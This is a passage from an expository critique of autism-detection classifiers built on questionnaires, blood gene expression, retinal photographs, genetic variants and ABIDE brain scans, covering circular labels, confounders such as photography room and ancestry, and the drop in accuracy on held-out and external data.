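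Wall and colleagues pointed out that the ADOS had placed all eight wrongly flagged people on the autism spectrum, and that five already had a related diagnosis such as Asperger's syndrome. The ADI-R labels, rather than the tree, may therefore have been wrong. But the 99.9 percent figure also relies on ADI-R labels, so the same doubt applies to it.

Wall and colleagues had few controls, so they simulated 1,000 by drawing each answer at random from those of 92 real non-autistic people. Specificity on these was 99.9 percent, but 75 of the 92 were the controls from the training data, so the simulation mostly reshuffled answers used to train the tree. On another 1,000 simulated controls, whose scores fell just short of the ADI-R's cutoffs, specificity was 93.8 percent.

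Duda, Kosmicki and Wall (2014), in *Testing the accuracy of an observation-based classifier for rapid detection of autism*, tested the eight-item ADOS classifier on a larger sample of 2,616 score sheets from five collections. By the ADOS scoring rule, 2,333 of the children were on the autism spectrum and 283 were not. The table compares the classifier's accuracy in each test with the accuracy of classifying everyone as autistic.

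| Test | Autistic / not autistic | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling everybody autistic | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ADI-R questions, two outside collections | 1,976 / 17 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 52.9% |
| Eight ADOS items, scored against the ADOS result | 2,333 / 283 | 95.5% | 89.2% | 97.7% | 77.4% |
| Eight ADOS items, scored against clinical diagnosis | 789 / 18 | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 83.3% |

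In the last row, the classifier was less accurate than calling every child autistic. It classified 38 children as not autistic, but clinicians had diagnosed 23 of them as autistic. It correctly classified 15 of the 18 non-autistic children, a specificity of 83.3 percent, with an interval of 61 to 94 percent.

The middle row is more informative. Most of the 283 non-spectrum children had joined a study because somebody suspected autism or a learning delay, so they were harder to distinguish from autistic children than healthy volunteers would be. The classifier correctly identified 77 percent of them as non-spectrum, which is respectable but well below the 94 percent that the original study reported for simulated controls. The sample was not fully independent. AGRE supplied nearly all of the original training data and 817 of the 2,616 score sheets in this sample, and Duda and colleagues do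 not mention removing children whose data had been used to train the classifier.

### An attempt to reproduce the shortened instruments

In 2015, Bone and colleagues published a critique of both 2012 studies and tried to reproduce them. The team included computer scientists and autism specialists, among them Catherine Lord, who helped create the ADOS and the ADI-R. They used a newer download of AGRE and a second dataset with many more non-autistic people. They scored classifiers by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives both groups equal weight, so a classifier that labels everyone autistic scores 50 percent.

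Bone and colleagues also restored the middle groups that Wall's team had left out of the training data in both 2012 studies (the ADOS's "autism spectrum" band and AGRE's similar categories for the ADI-R). They argued that leaving out these borderline cases had made the task much easier.

| Task | Shortened set of items | All items |
|---|---|---|
| ADOS, AGRE, middle band left out | 87% | 96% |
| ADOS, second dataset, middle band left out | 94% | 99% |
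| ADOS, second dataset, middle band included | 83% | 90% |
| ADI-R, AGRE, middle categories left out | 99% | 99% |
| ADI-R, AGRE, middle categories included | 89% | 88% |
| ADI-R, second dataset, middle categories included | 80% | 87% |

The ADOS result in the first row is weak evidence, although the drop from 100 percent in the original study to 87 looks like the clearest failure. AGRE had only 12 non-spectrum children, of whom the classifier correctly classified nine, and each further mistake among them would have lowered the score by about four points. The figures from the second dataset are more reliable because it had 102 non-spectrum children. Including the middle band in that dataset lowered the score for the eight items by 11 points.

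With the middle categories left out, as in the original study, the seven ADI-R questions again scored 99 percent in AGRE. They did no worse there than the full set of questions even with those categories included, but in the second dataset they did seven points worse. This would be expected if the choice of questions partly fitted peculiarities of AGRE.

The choice of ADOS items was also unstable. When Bone and colleagues repeated the selection on the newer AGRE download, the algorithm picked nine items, only five of which were among the original eight. The 21 items that Wall's group had discarded did as well as the eight, or slightly better. Many different subsets of the ADOS can apparently replace the full set, so there is no reason to think these eight are especially informative about autism. Bone and colleagues trained a new tree on the chosen items in each round of cross-validation,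 so they tested only Wall's selection of items, not the finished classifiers.

Using fewer items may also save no time, because an examiner scores an ADOS item after watching the child through the whole session, and nobody has shown that the scores are reliable without the full session. *Neurodevelopmental heterogeneity and computational approaches for understanding autism* and *Study protocol of the ASD-Net, the German research consortium* repeat this objection. It applies less to the ADI-R, where an interviewer can ask some questions separately from the rest. Bone and colleagues were surprised that Wall's group had not asked parents only the seven questions and compared the results with a full interview.

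Wall rejected the criticism in Furfaro (2018), *How Dennis Wall became the 'bad boy' of autism research*, maintaining that the 2012 work "was not flawed" and suggesting that some tension was natural when computer science meets clinical practice. The psychiatrist John Constantino, an adviser to Wall's company Cognoa, called Wall's approach a new generation of assessment. Fred Shic, who also works on automated screening, thought the early studies were flawed and the later ones more careful. He added that reported accuracies near 100 percent make it harder for others to publish lower figures from more rigorous work.

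Later studies took up some of the objections. In *Mobile detection of autism through machine learning on home video*, a 2018 study from Wall's group, Tariq, Daniels and colleagues had raters without clinical training score features from three-minute home videos, without knowing the children's diagnoses. This directly tested whether people can score a few behaviours without a full ADOS session. *Use of machine learning to improve autism screening and diagnostic instruments*, a follow-up to the critique, compared 1,264 autistic people with 462 people who had other developmental or psychiatric disorders.

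In *Identifying predictive features of autism spectrum disorders in a clinical sample*, five items from the ADOS module for adolescents and adults did about as well as the full instrument. The study covered 673 people assessed for autism, 385 of whom received the diagnosis. The other 288 had also been suspected of being autistic, which made the two groups hard to tell apart. The scores still came from complete sessions, so the result shows that the ADOS contains redundant items but doesn't show that a five-item test would work.

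### Labels calculated from the same answers

Wall's group scored both shortened-instrument classifiers mainly against the full instruments' results, not against a clinician's independent diagnosis. The labels were therefore mostly calculated from the same score sheets that supplied the features, a problem that more controls would not have solved.

Duda and colleagues give the full calculation for the eight-item classifier. The original ADOS rule places a child on the spectrum if the social items total at least 4, the communication items at least 2, and both together at least 7. A child with 4 social points and 2 communication points totals 6 and is labeled "non-spectrum". One more point on any of these items would change the label to "autism spectrum". A model with access to all these items could match every label by learning only this rule.

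A model with only some of the items is still bound to agree with the rule to some extent. By Bone and colleagues' count, the rule adds up 12 of the 29 items. Two of the classifier's eight items concern play, which the rule does not count, so at most six of the eight can be among the 12. Now suppose an examiner fills in all 12 items by rolling dice. If items are independent and equally variable, the sum of *m* of them correlates with the sum of all *n* at

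√(*m*/*n*)

so six items would correlate with the total at √(6/12), or 0.71, even though the scores are pure noise. Duda and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.81 in strength between their classifier's score and the ADOS. Scores for a real child are more alike than dice rolls, which raises the correlation further, so a figure of 0.81 is weak evidence that the eight items detect autism.

Examiner errors can raise a classifier's measured accuracy. If an examiner misjudges a child's eye contact, the mistake affects both the label and the classifier's input, usually in the same direction, so the classifier can be counted as correct when it matches the error. A second examiner who saw the child on another day could expose the mistake. Comparing the classifier with a clinician's diagnosis reduces the problem but does not remove it, because clinicians normally take the ADOS result into account.

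Screening questionnaires can produce an even purer case. Imagine a public dataset with answers to ten yes-or-no questions, each worth 0 or 1 point, and a column headed "autistic" that contains "yes" for everyone with at least seven points. Take the linear rule

−6.5 + x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀

and flag anyone who scores above zero. A person with seven points gets 0.5 and a person with six gets −0.5, so the rule matches the column for all 1,024 possible sets of answers. A model trained on a few hundred people can come very close to this rule, and its cross-validated accuracy will be close to 100 percent.

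External validation would not reveal the problem. If researchers in another country use the same questionnaire and cutoff to label their own participants as autistic or not, the model will score close to 100 percent there too, because adding up points works the same way everywhere. The model can detect autism only as well as the questionnaire does. If the questionnaire flags 80 percent of the people whom clinicians diagnose as autistic and clears 80 percent of the rest, a model that copies it perfectly will do the same. Anyone using such a dataset therefore needs to check its documentation for whether the diagnosis came from a clinician or from the total score.

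### Choosing among 42,840 blood-test models

Bao and colleagues (2022) tried to detect autism from gene expression, the activity levels of genes, in blood samples from 240 children aged one to four. They trained 42,840 models on 93 autistic and 82 typically developing children, combining different ways of processing the data with different classification methods. Of these, 1,822 had an AUROC above 0.80, and 742 of those again scored above 0.80 on 65 held-out children, 34 of them autistic. Bao and colleagues then merged the 742 into one ensemble by Bayesian averaging. According to The Transmitter's *‘Science working as it should’*, the ensemble was 80 to 86 percent accurate.

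Days after publication, an anonymous commenter on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers, objected to the last step because the held-back children had been used to choose the models in the ensemble, which left no one to test it on. Some of the 742 models will have passed by luck, and that luck inflates the ensemble's score. By a standard approximation, a model with a true AUROC of 0.75 would score above 0.80 about one time in five on a test set of this size.

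Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at Oxford, was less worried about overfitting when she reviewed the study on her blog (deevybee, 2022, *Biomarkers to screen for autism (again)*). When Bao and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses at random and re-ran all 42,840 models on the training children, the median AUROC was 0.51 and 95 percent of the scores fell between 0.42 and 0.65. With the real diagnoses, about 4 percent of the models scored above 0.80 in training, and 41 percent of those also did in the held-back children. Bishop thought this was hard to explain as noise. The commenter answered that the pattern could be real in these children and still not hold in others, and that Bao and colleagues should have kept some data untouched until the end.

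The two positions are compatible. The 742 successes are good evidence that the blood samples differed between the groups, though they count as far fewer than 742 separate confirmations because all the models learned from the same children. The ensemble's accuracy, however, is not an estimate of how well it would classify new children. Yanli Zhang-James, a psychiatry researcher whom The Transmitter consulted, similarly considered the individual models' results sound but the choice of models for the ensemble circular.

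Eric Courchesne, who led the study, denied any circularity. He argued that the training had stayed separate from the test set, and that the ensemble was meant to show whether combining models improved results on the same children. The ensemble did better than most of the single models. His argument justifies comparing the ensemble with those models, but not using its accuracy to predict how well it would classify other children.

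Bishop's main reservations were about how the test would be used. If it had 85 percent sensitivity and specificity, and a health service applied it to 1,000 children of whom 1 in 31 was autistic, it would flag about 27 of the 32 autistic children and about 145 of the others. Only 16 percent of the flagged children would be autistic. The test might be more useful for children who have an autistic sibling or whose parents are concerned, but then the right comparison group is unaffected siblings and children with other developmental problems. Bishop thought, based on the code Bao and colleagues had deposited, that they had data on such children, but the paper did not report any.

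Bishop also asked whether a second blood sample from the same child would give the same result, since gene expression might change with the time of day or a recent meal. Courchesne replied that the same person had drawn every child's blood and that the team had taken repeat samples from about 30 children, 9 to 24 months apart. About 91 percent of the 1,822 models performed equally well on those samples, a finding the team had left out of the published paper. Because these children came from the training group, the repeat samples are evidence that the measurements are stable over time, but not that the models work on children outside that group. Courchesne said the team would next test the ensemble on an independent sample and check whether it could distinguish autism from language delay.

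## Perfect scores where autistic people and controls were recorded differently

Using different people for training and testing does not protect a classifier from a confounder present in both sets. Such a confounder may explain the perfect score of a classifier that uses photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Participants' ancestry caused a similar problem for a 2012 genetic classifier.

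### Retinal photographs from two rooms

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, used 1,890 photographs of 479 autistic children and adolescents and 479 controls of the same ages and sexes. Their average age was 7.8, and 82 percent were boys. The child psychiatry department at Severance Hospital in Seoul recruited the autistic group between April and October 2022. The controls' photographs came from the records of the hospital's eye department and dated from December 2007 to February 2023.

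Kim and colleagues shrank each photograph to 224 × 224 pixels and trained neural networks in sets of five, combining each set's outputs into one prediction. They held back 15 percent of the children for testing and never split a child's two eyes between the training and test sets. Average AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and accuracy over ten rounds were all 1.00. The results were the same when they changed the size of the test set or used only the four-year-olds.

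Luck cannot explain this. A single test set would hold about 144 children, and if a model classifies all of them correctly, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 97 to 100 percent. The networks can clearly separate these two collections of photographs, but it is much less clear that they do so by detecting autism.

A critique on the website Thinking Person's Guide to Autism quotes the study's supplement on how staff took the pictures. They photographed all the autistic children over seven months in "a space dedicated to their needs", with caregivers present, and all the controls over fifteen years in a general eye examination room. A model that could recognise the dedicated room, for example by its lighting or camera settings, would score 100 percent. The critique suggests that the equipment probably differed too, but the quoted passage doesn't confirm this.

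The critique compares this with an early skin-cancer classifier at Stanford University. Dermatologists tend to photograph worrying lesions with a ruler beside them, and the classifier had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using a single hospital may limit how far their findings generalise, but argue that it also controlled for variation due to photographic settings. However, a single hospital with two rooms and a fifteen-year archive does not provide that control.

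### Clues in the images and the scores

Most of the controls' photographs had panels printed with details such as age, sex and examination date. Kim and colleagues cropped 10 percent from the top and bottom of the images to remove these panels. They describe this step only for the models that compared autistic children with controls, which suggests that the autistic children's photographs had no panels. If so, the two sets of images probably passed through different software or export settings. Cropping would not remove any resulting differences in sharpness, colour or file compression.

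The perfect agreement with the diagnoses is suspicious, because diagnoses contain errors. In Golden and colleagues' study, the ADOS-2 and the psychologist's diagnosis disagreed about some children. The controls in Seoul had no recorded psychiatric disorder, but nobody reported assessing them for autism. If 1 percent of them were autistic without a diagnosis, that would be about five children. A model that detected autism in the retina should have flagged them, and each would have counted as an error. A model that recognized the room would not have made these errors, because the room always matches the label, even when the label is wrong.

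Thinking Person's Guide to Autism makes the same argument about undiagnosed children. The argument could fail if the controls included no autistic children, but this is unlikely in a group of 479 that is mostly boys.

Kim and colleagues also reported perfect calibration, meaning that the probabilities a model gives match how often it is right. They used the Brier score, among other measures, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. In their models of symptom severity, the Brier score equals the error rate, at 0.34 for a model with 66 percent accuracy and 0.52 for one with 48 percent. This happens when the score is calculated from yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 or 0, instead of probabilities, which is probably what they did. If so, a model that makes no mistakes automatically gets a perfect Brier score, and the calibration result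 adds no information beyond the accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also tested the models on 962 photographs from a public collection covering 39 eye diseases and conditions. The models' average uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.8 for these images and 0.01 for the hospital's own test images. Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that the models could detect unfamiliar images. But the two sets of photographs differed both in the eyes they showed and in where they were taken, so either difference could have caused the higher uncertainty. The collection has no autism diagnoses, so this was not an external test of autism detection.

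The collection also contained 38 photographs of healthy eyes, which Kim and colleagues left out because their own data already included healthy children. These photographs would have been informative because nearly all of the people in them were presumably not autistic. A model that detects autism should classify almost all of them as not autistic, whichever camera took the picture.

### Comparisons within the autistic group

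Kim and colleagues also used the same photographs to train models that separate autistic children with more severe symptoms from those with milder ones. This comparison partly controls for recording conditions, because the hospital photographed all of these children in the dedicated room in 2022. The researchers measured severity with the ADOS-2 and with the SRS-2 (Social Responsiveness Scale, Second Edition), a questionnaire that caregivers usually fill in.

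| Comparison | Recorded alike? | Photographs | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic children and controls | No | 1,890 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) |
| ADOS-2 severity, 8 or more and below 8 | Yes | 305 | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) |
| SRS-2 severity, 76 or more and below 76 | Yes | 556 | 0.44 (0.38–0.50) |

When recording conditions were roughly constant, performance fell from perfect to moderate on one scale and to no better than chance on the other, the SRS-2. Kim and colleagues suggest that the SRS-2 result was worse because a caregiver's questionnaire measures severity less accurately than a trained examiner does.

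A fall like this would be expected if the perfect score came from the recording conditions, but there are other explanations. The severity models were trained on far fewer photographs. The ADOS-2 severity scores averaged 7.0 with a standard deviation of 1.3, so many children were within a point or two of the cutoff, and the "severe" and "mild to moderate" groups were not very different. A retinal sign of autism could also be present or absent regardless of how severe the symptoms are. The severity results are therefore modest evidence against the main finding, weaker than the evidence from the two rooms or the perfect match with the labels.

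### The biological case for the optic disc

Kim and colleagues ranked the areas of each photograph by their importance to the models, then blacked out the least important in steps of 5 percent. The AUROC did not fall noticeably even when 95 percent of the image was blacked out. The important area was around the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

They give a biological reason why this might be so. The retina is connected to the brain anatomically and in embryonic development, so it may reflect differences in the brain. Several studies have found that the retina's layer of nerve fibres is thinner in autistic people, and in general this layer is thicker in eyes with larger optic discs. Mice with mutations in genes associated with autism also have abnormalities in the retina and visual cortex. These findings make an average retinal difference plausible, and the Thinking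 Person's Guide to Autism critique agrees that retinal scans might eventually help to identify autism.

A perfect score requires a very large difference between the groups. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC equals Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is Cohen's *d*. An AUROC that rounds to 1.00 must be at least 0.995, which requires a *d* of about 3.6. The largest representative *d* that Loth and colleagues found in any area of autism research was 1.1.

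Known retinal differences are also small by comparison. *A machine learning approach for retinal images analysis* (Lai, Lee and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which nerve fibre thickness in one quadrant of the retina averaged 71.9 (SD 12.0) in people with Asperger syndrome and 79.9 (SD 6.2) in controls, a *d* of about 0.8. In the paper's own sample, autistic participants had optic discs about 7 percent wider than those of controls, a *d* of roughly 0.65. Disc width alone would classify about 63 percent of people correctly. A neural network can combine many features, but a perfect score would require far more information than these measurements contain.

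The direction of the difference is also a problem. Lai and colleagues found larger discs in the autistic group, but autistic people should have smaller discs on average if their nerve fibre layer is thinner and a thinner layer goes with a smaller disc.

The erasing test does not rule out recording conditions as an explanation for the scores. The optic disc is usually the brightest part of a retinal photograph, so a difference in exposure could show up there as easily as anywhere else. The disc's position in the frame depends on where the child is looking, which might differ between a calm room with a caregiver and an ordinary examination. Kim and colleagues also ranked the areas using the complete image, so the shape and position of the patch left visible can carry information from the parts they erased.

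Lai and colleagues had already reported a retinal classifier with 95.7 percent sensitivity and 91.3 percent specificity, based on 23 matched pairs in Hong Kong. They used one camera model throughout, which removes one possible confounder. However, the autistic participants came from three special schools for students with autism and mild to moderate intellectual disability, while the controls came from an optometry clinic that served mainstream schools. The classifier could have learned signs of intellectual disability or of where the photographs were taken. Intellectual disability is a possible confounder in the Seoul data too, because the autistic children with a recorded IQ averaged 70 and Kim and colleagues had no IQ scores for the controls.

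### A test that would separate the retina from the room

The critique proposes photographing every child in the room prepared for the autistic children. That would work, but testing the finished models could give a quicker answer. Researchers would need photographs of autistic children taken in the general examination room and of non-autistic children taken in the prepared room. If the models respond to the retina, they should flag the autistic children and clear the others, but if they respond to the room, they should do the opposite.

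Kim and colleagues excluded people with a psychiatric diagnosis, including autism, from the controls, so the eye department's archive may already contain some of these photographs, taken when autistic children came for ordinary eye examinations. Using only controls photographed between April and October 2022 would also remove any effect of changes in equipment over the years, but not the effect of the room.

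A stronger test would fix the models and cutoff beforehand and apply them at another hospital, where one team would photograph autistic and non-autistic children in mixed order on the same camera. The non-autistic children should include some with attention or language difficulties, because Kim and colleagues say the main remaining challenge is distinguishing autism from other conditions. Nobody appears to have published a test of their models at another hospital. Until somebody does, the score of 1.00 is evidence that the two sets of photographs differ, but very weak evidence that a retinal photograph can identify autism.

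### How ancestry becomes a confounder

In a genetic study, ancestry can play the same role as the room. Populations differ in how common many genetic variants are, usually for reasons unrelated to any disease. *Effects of population structure on genetic association studies* explains that if researchers draw cases and controls from different mixtures of populations, these variants will differ in frequency between the two groups and so appear to be associated with the disease.

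Suppose 30 of 100 autistic people have north-eastern European ancestry, while the other 70 and all 100 controls have north-western European ancestry. A model that detects only ancestry, and calls everyone with north-eastern ancestry autistic, is right for 30 autistic people and all 100 controls, an accuracy of 65 percent. A real model would use many variants that each weakly indicate ancestry, so its output would look like a genetic risk score for autism.

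*Predicting the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder using gene pathway analysis* (Skafidas, Testa and colleagues, 2012) reported a classifier that used 237 common variants in 146 genes. The classifier gave each variant a positive or negative weight, added up the weights, and flagged anyone whose total exceeded a cutoff. It was right for 85.6 percent of the cases in the main sample and for about 70 percent of people in a separate validation sample.

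The autistic people in the training data came from AGRE, the American family collection that Wall's group also used. The controls were Utah residents of northern and western European descent from a study of genetic differences between populations. Skafidas and colleagues chose them over the autistic people's relatives because relatives may carry some of the same autism-related variants. They also knew that ancestry could be a problem and tried to include only people genetically similar to the Utah group, according to Discover. Critics argued that this was not enough, because more of the remaining autistic people than of the controls had ancestors from north-eastern Europe.

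Grant Belgard and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published that criticism in April 2013. In *Save your money*, Belgard (2013) explains that the full classifier was proprietary, so the team could examine only its strongest variants. They had data on 19 of these and used them to calculate approximate scores for several groups.

| Group | Share flagged as autistic |
|---|---|
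| Autistic people in AGRE | 28% |
| Non-autistic people in AGRE | 31% |
| Finnish people from a study unrelated to autism | 29% |
| British people from the same study | 17% |
| The Utah group used to train the classifier | 12% |

The approximate classifier flagged autistic people no more often than their non-autistic relatives, but it flagged Finns more than twice as often as the Utah group. The variants that supposedly raised the risk of autism were more common in north-eastern than in north-western Europe, and the supposedly protective ones were less common.

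Relatives are a useful comparison because they share much of their ancestry with the autistic people. Skafidas and colleagues reasonably objected that relatives also share autism-related variants, which would narrow the gap between the groups. But if the 19 variants were strongly associated with autism, the autistic people should still have scored somewhat higher on average than their relatives.

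### Validation with the same confounder

The classifier had passed a test on an independent cohort, in which the 737 autistic people came from the Simons Simplex Collection and the controls from a British birth cohort. As Belgard points out, the autistic group was again a diverse set of European Americans and the controls were again from north-western Europe, so a model that detected only ancestry would also have passed. In the example above, a second sample with the same mixture would again give 65 percent accuracy. An independent cohort exposes a confounder only if the confounder is absent from it or works differently there.

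Skafidas's team replied in January 2014 that 19 variants were too few to judge the full classifier. They retrained it on the variants available in all their datasets and reported that ancestry accounted for less than 6 percent of the total difference in score when they used the full set. The retrained version correctly classified 82 percent of Finnish, 78 percent of British and 67 percent of Spanish controls. In a further analysis that pooled several collections, its accuracy was 66 percent, its sensitivity 63 percent and its specificity 67 percent.

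This reply weakens the claim that the classifier detects only north-eastern ancestry, because the retrained model classified Finns as non-autistic more often than the other groups. But ancestry may still have affected the results. The model wrongly flagged 33 percent of the Spanish controls as autistic and 18 percent of the Finnish ones, although sampling error may account for some of that gap. The autistic people and the controls in the pooled analysis also came from different collections, so the 66 percent could reflect other differences between them.

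*Genetic Test for Autism Refuted* (Yong) describes a replication attempt in which a team led by Benjamin Neale at Massachusetts General Hospital used a larger sample and found that the variants did not accurately predict autism. In *Response to Robinson et al*, a reply to that team's paper, Skafidas, Testa and colleagues (2015) wrote that the team had blamed ancestry and "call rates", the share of variants for which a genotyping platform gives a usable reading. If cases and controls are genotyped on different platforms, a model may learn which platform produced the data, just as an image classifier may learn which room a photograph was taken in.

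Together, this failed replication and the comparison with relatives make it likely that most of the original accuracy came from differences between the collections.

Geneticists' standard way to reduce this problem is to use principal components analysis to find the main axes along which people's genomes vary, which often follow ancestry, and then remove the part of each variant that these axes predict. *Machine learning analysis of exome trios to contrast the genomic architecture* describes doing this with four axes to compare autism and schizophrenia, where the data on the two conditions came from different databases. The correction works best when both groups include people from each ancestry. If nearly all the cases have one ancestry and nearly all the controls another, removing ancestry also removes most of any real difference between them. The correction also doesn't remove every difference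 between genotyping platforms.

### How the perfect score spread

Fulks (2024) soon repeated the score of 1.00 from Seoul without the paper's qualifications in a company blog post, *100% accurate diagnosis of Autism simply by AI reading*, adding "Really, it's true!" to the title. Kim and colleagues had described retinal photographs only as a possible screening tool and had called for tests at several centres.

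By 2026, near-perfect accuracy had become a starting point for new work. Edward Kang, a high-school student who won second place in that year's Regeneron Science Talent Search, developed a tool that identifies autism and ADHD from retinal images. The Star's *A teenager just turned eye scans into an AI test for autism* (2026) reported that it might lead to earlier diagnoses. In Smithsonian Magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an AI Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD*, Kang said that distinguishing autistic from neurotypical people was not very difficult, because "existing studies have already achieved close to 100 percent accuracy". He therefore considered distinguishing autism from ADHD harder and more clinically important.

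Kang is right that clinicians need to distinguish autism from ADHD. But the published figures do not establish that even the easier task, distinguishing autistic people from controls, is solved, because the two groups in the largest of these studies differed in where and when staff photographed them. A classifier for autism and ADHD would raise the same doubt unless its developers had photographs of both groups taken in the same rooms, with the same cameras and in the same years.

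## Brain-scan classifiers on hidden data, unseen sites and new cohorts

The Seoul classifier scored perfectly on two groups of children photographed in different rooms. Brain-scan researchers can more easily avoid that problem, because every site in ABIDE's first release scanned both autistic people and controls. The dataset is also large enough to hold back hundreds of people, or whole sites, for testing. Brain-scan classifiers have therefore undergone harder tests than most other kinds. Most have scored above chance, but well below the best published figures.

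### From a scan to a table of connections

Classifiers that use resting-state scans, like Dong and colleagues', mostly learn from connections, which are correlations between the signals of pairs of brain regions. Software first corrects the images for head movement and aligns each brain to a standard template, which an atlas divides into regions. In the ABIDE sample used in *A Hybrid Spatial Statistical Learning Framework for Individualized Probability Estimation* (Fuentes and Patterson, 2026), each region's signal had a median of 176 time points (range 78 to 296).

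Many researchers convert each correlation *r* to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which makes the measurement error about the same size for weak and strong correlations. The atlas determines the number of connections. One with 39 regions gives 741, and one with 7,266 gives 26.4 million.

Each connection is an estimate. If the time points were independent, the standard error of *z* would be 1/√(T − 3) for T time points, or 0.08 for a scan with 176 time points and 0.12 for one with 78. The true error is larger because blood oxygen changes slowly, so consecutive images resemble each other. Two scans of the same person therefore give different tables, which limits how well any classifier can do.

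### Early results from the pooled sites

In *Multisite functional connectivity MRI classification of autism* (2013), Nielsen and colleagues tried to repeat earlier work that had classified about 80 percent of people correctly. They used all 26.4 million connections in 964 people from 16 ABIDE sites. To classify each person, they used the other 963 to estimate the value of each connection in an autistic person and in a control of the same age, sex and handedness, adjusted for site. A connection counted towards autism if the person's value was closer to the autistic estimate, and connections that differed more strongly between the two groups counted for more.

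The method classified 55.7 percent of people correctly when it used every connection. The best of five versions used only the connections that differed most reliably between the groups and reached 60.0 percent, with a sensitivity of 62 percent and a specificity of 58 percent. Labeling everyone non-autistic would have been correct for 53.6 percent. Accuracy was higher at sites with longer scans, as expected if noise in the connections was part of the problem.

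Heinsfeld, Franco and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of autism spectrum disorder using deep learning and the ABIDE dataset*, reached 70 percent accuracy on 1,035 people. The previous best on the full dataset was 67 percent, from Abraham and colleagues. Heinsfeld's team first trained two networks, without using any diagnoses, to reconstruct each person's 19,900 connections from a partly erased copy. This compressed the connections into 1,000 numbers and then 600. They then used the diagnoses to train a classifier that started from these compressed versions.

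Heinsfeld and colleagues noted that accuracies above 90 percent came only from studies with dozens of participants, and they cited single-site results as high as 97 percent. The very high single-site scores are more likely to have come from small samples and the testing errors that go with them than from people at one site, scanned on one machine, being easier to classify. According to *ASD-DiagNet*, a later paper on the same data, the Heinsfeld method averaged only 52 percent when trained and tested on each of the 17 sites separately. Heinsfeld and colleagues attributed this to having too few people per site for training, which is plausible for a large network. Still, if single-site uniformity made classification easy, some of that advantage should have been visible.

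### A competition with hidden scans

Researchers who cross-validate on ABIDE can keep adjusting a model until its score improves. Traut, Heuer and colleagues prevented this in a 2018 competition called IMPAC, which offered cash prizes for the ten best entries and is described in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (2022). They doubted published accuracies above 95 percent, one of which came from a study of 50 autistic people and 42 controls.

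The competition's organisers assembled scans of 2,117 people, 947 of them autistic. They gave entrants the data of 1,150 people, all from ABIDE, and kept back the data of the other 967, who were more ABIDE participants and about 190 people from the Robert Debré Hospital in Paris. Entrants submitted code, which a central server trained on the public data and scored on the hidden data. Until the competition closed, entrants could see only their cross-validated score on the public data. Sixty-one teams submitted 589 entries.

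A combination of the ten best models reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the hidden data. With a low cutoff, it detected 89 percent of autistic people but flagged half of the controls. With a high cutoff, it flagged only 3 percent of controls but detected 25 percent of autistic people. Models given only functional scans scored 0.79, while those given only brain anatomy scored 0.66.

Removing the regions that mattered most to the models, up to half of the brain, barely reduced their performance. Traut and colleagues concluded that the information was spread across the whole brain. This could reflect a subtle, widespread difference in autism, but it could also reflect head movement, which disturbs correlations throughout a scan.

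The ABIDE part of the hidden data was already public, so a team with experience of the dataset might have developed its methods on some of those people. The organisers later discovered that they had forgotten to remove 56 people from the Paris group who were already in ABIDE. After they removed these people and recalculated the scores, the ranking of the top ten changed somewhat. The median AUROC was slightly higher for the remaining Paris participants than for the ABIDE participants (0.81 against 0.77), although the Paris scanner had half the magnetic field strength. Some of the 56 were probably in the training data, so Paris was not a wholly unseen site.

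Differences in sex may also have helped. In the hidden data, 88 percent of autistic people were male, compared with 68 percent of controls. For a yes-or-no feature such as being male, the AUROC is

½ + (share among autistic people − share among controls)/2

so sex alone would give 0.60. The public data had a similar but smaller imbalance from which a model could learn. Traut and colleagues found that adding age and sex to the functional scans raised the AUROC only from 0.79 to 0.80, but that does not settle the matter, since a brain scan already contains some information about a person's sex.

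### Simple models and overfitted ones

The entries ranged from logistic regression to deep networks. The deep networks did well on the public data but poorly on the hidden data, whereas many simpler models kept an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8. Six of the ten winners used logistic regression as their main classifier, and two used linear support vector machines. All ten replaced plain correlations with "tangent" connections, which measure how far a person's whole table of connections departs from an average table. Several combined predictions from different brain atlases.

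Traut and colleagues plotted every final entry's public score against its hidden score. Entries with a public AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 did about equally well on the hidden data, but public scores above 0.8 were not matched there. Between May and July, public scores rose without a comparable rise in hidden scores. Entrants had no incentive to overfit because the prizes depended only on the hidden data, but they used the public score to guide their changes, and many of their improvements fitted noise in the public data.

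The organisers' starter model, which used logistic regression and an atlas of 39 regions, had an AUROC of 0.716. Changing only the atlas, to one with 249 regions, raised this to 0.790. The best of the 589 entries scored 0.799, little better than the starter model with the finer atlas.

### The fall to 0.72 and the forecast of 0.83

After the competition, Traut and colleagues applied the combined model to scans from EU-AIMS, a European autism research project, with 360 autistic people and 268 controls. Its AUROC was 0.72. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC *A* corresponds to an accuracy of

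Φ(Φ⁻¹(*A*)/√2)

in a sample with equal numbers of each, where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. The fall from 0.80 to 0.72 is therefore a fall from about 72 to 66 percent.

Traut and colleagues suspected that IQ was responsible for the lower performance on EU-AIMS. Autistic people in EU-AIMS averaged 99 and controls 104, compared with 105 and 112 in the hidden data. The sex imbalance was also smaller in EU-AIMS, where 73 percent of the autistic people and 65 percent of the controls were male, so sex alone would give an AUROC of only 0.54. Neither explanation has been tested separately. Entries that ranked high on the hidden data also tended to rank high on EU-AIMS, so the competition picked out the better methods even though its results overestimated how well they would do elsewhere.

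Traut and colleagues also trained the models on different-sized shares of the public data. Performance was still rising at the full sample size, and they extrapolated an AUROC of 0.83 with 10,000 people. They concluded that the number of participants, not the variety among autistic people, was the main limit on accuracy.

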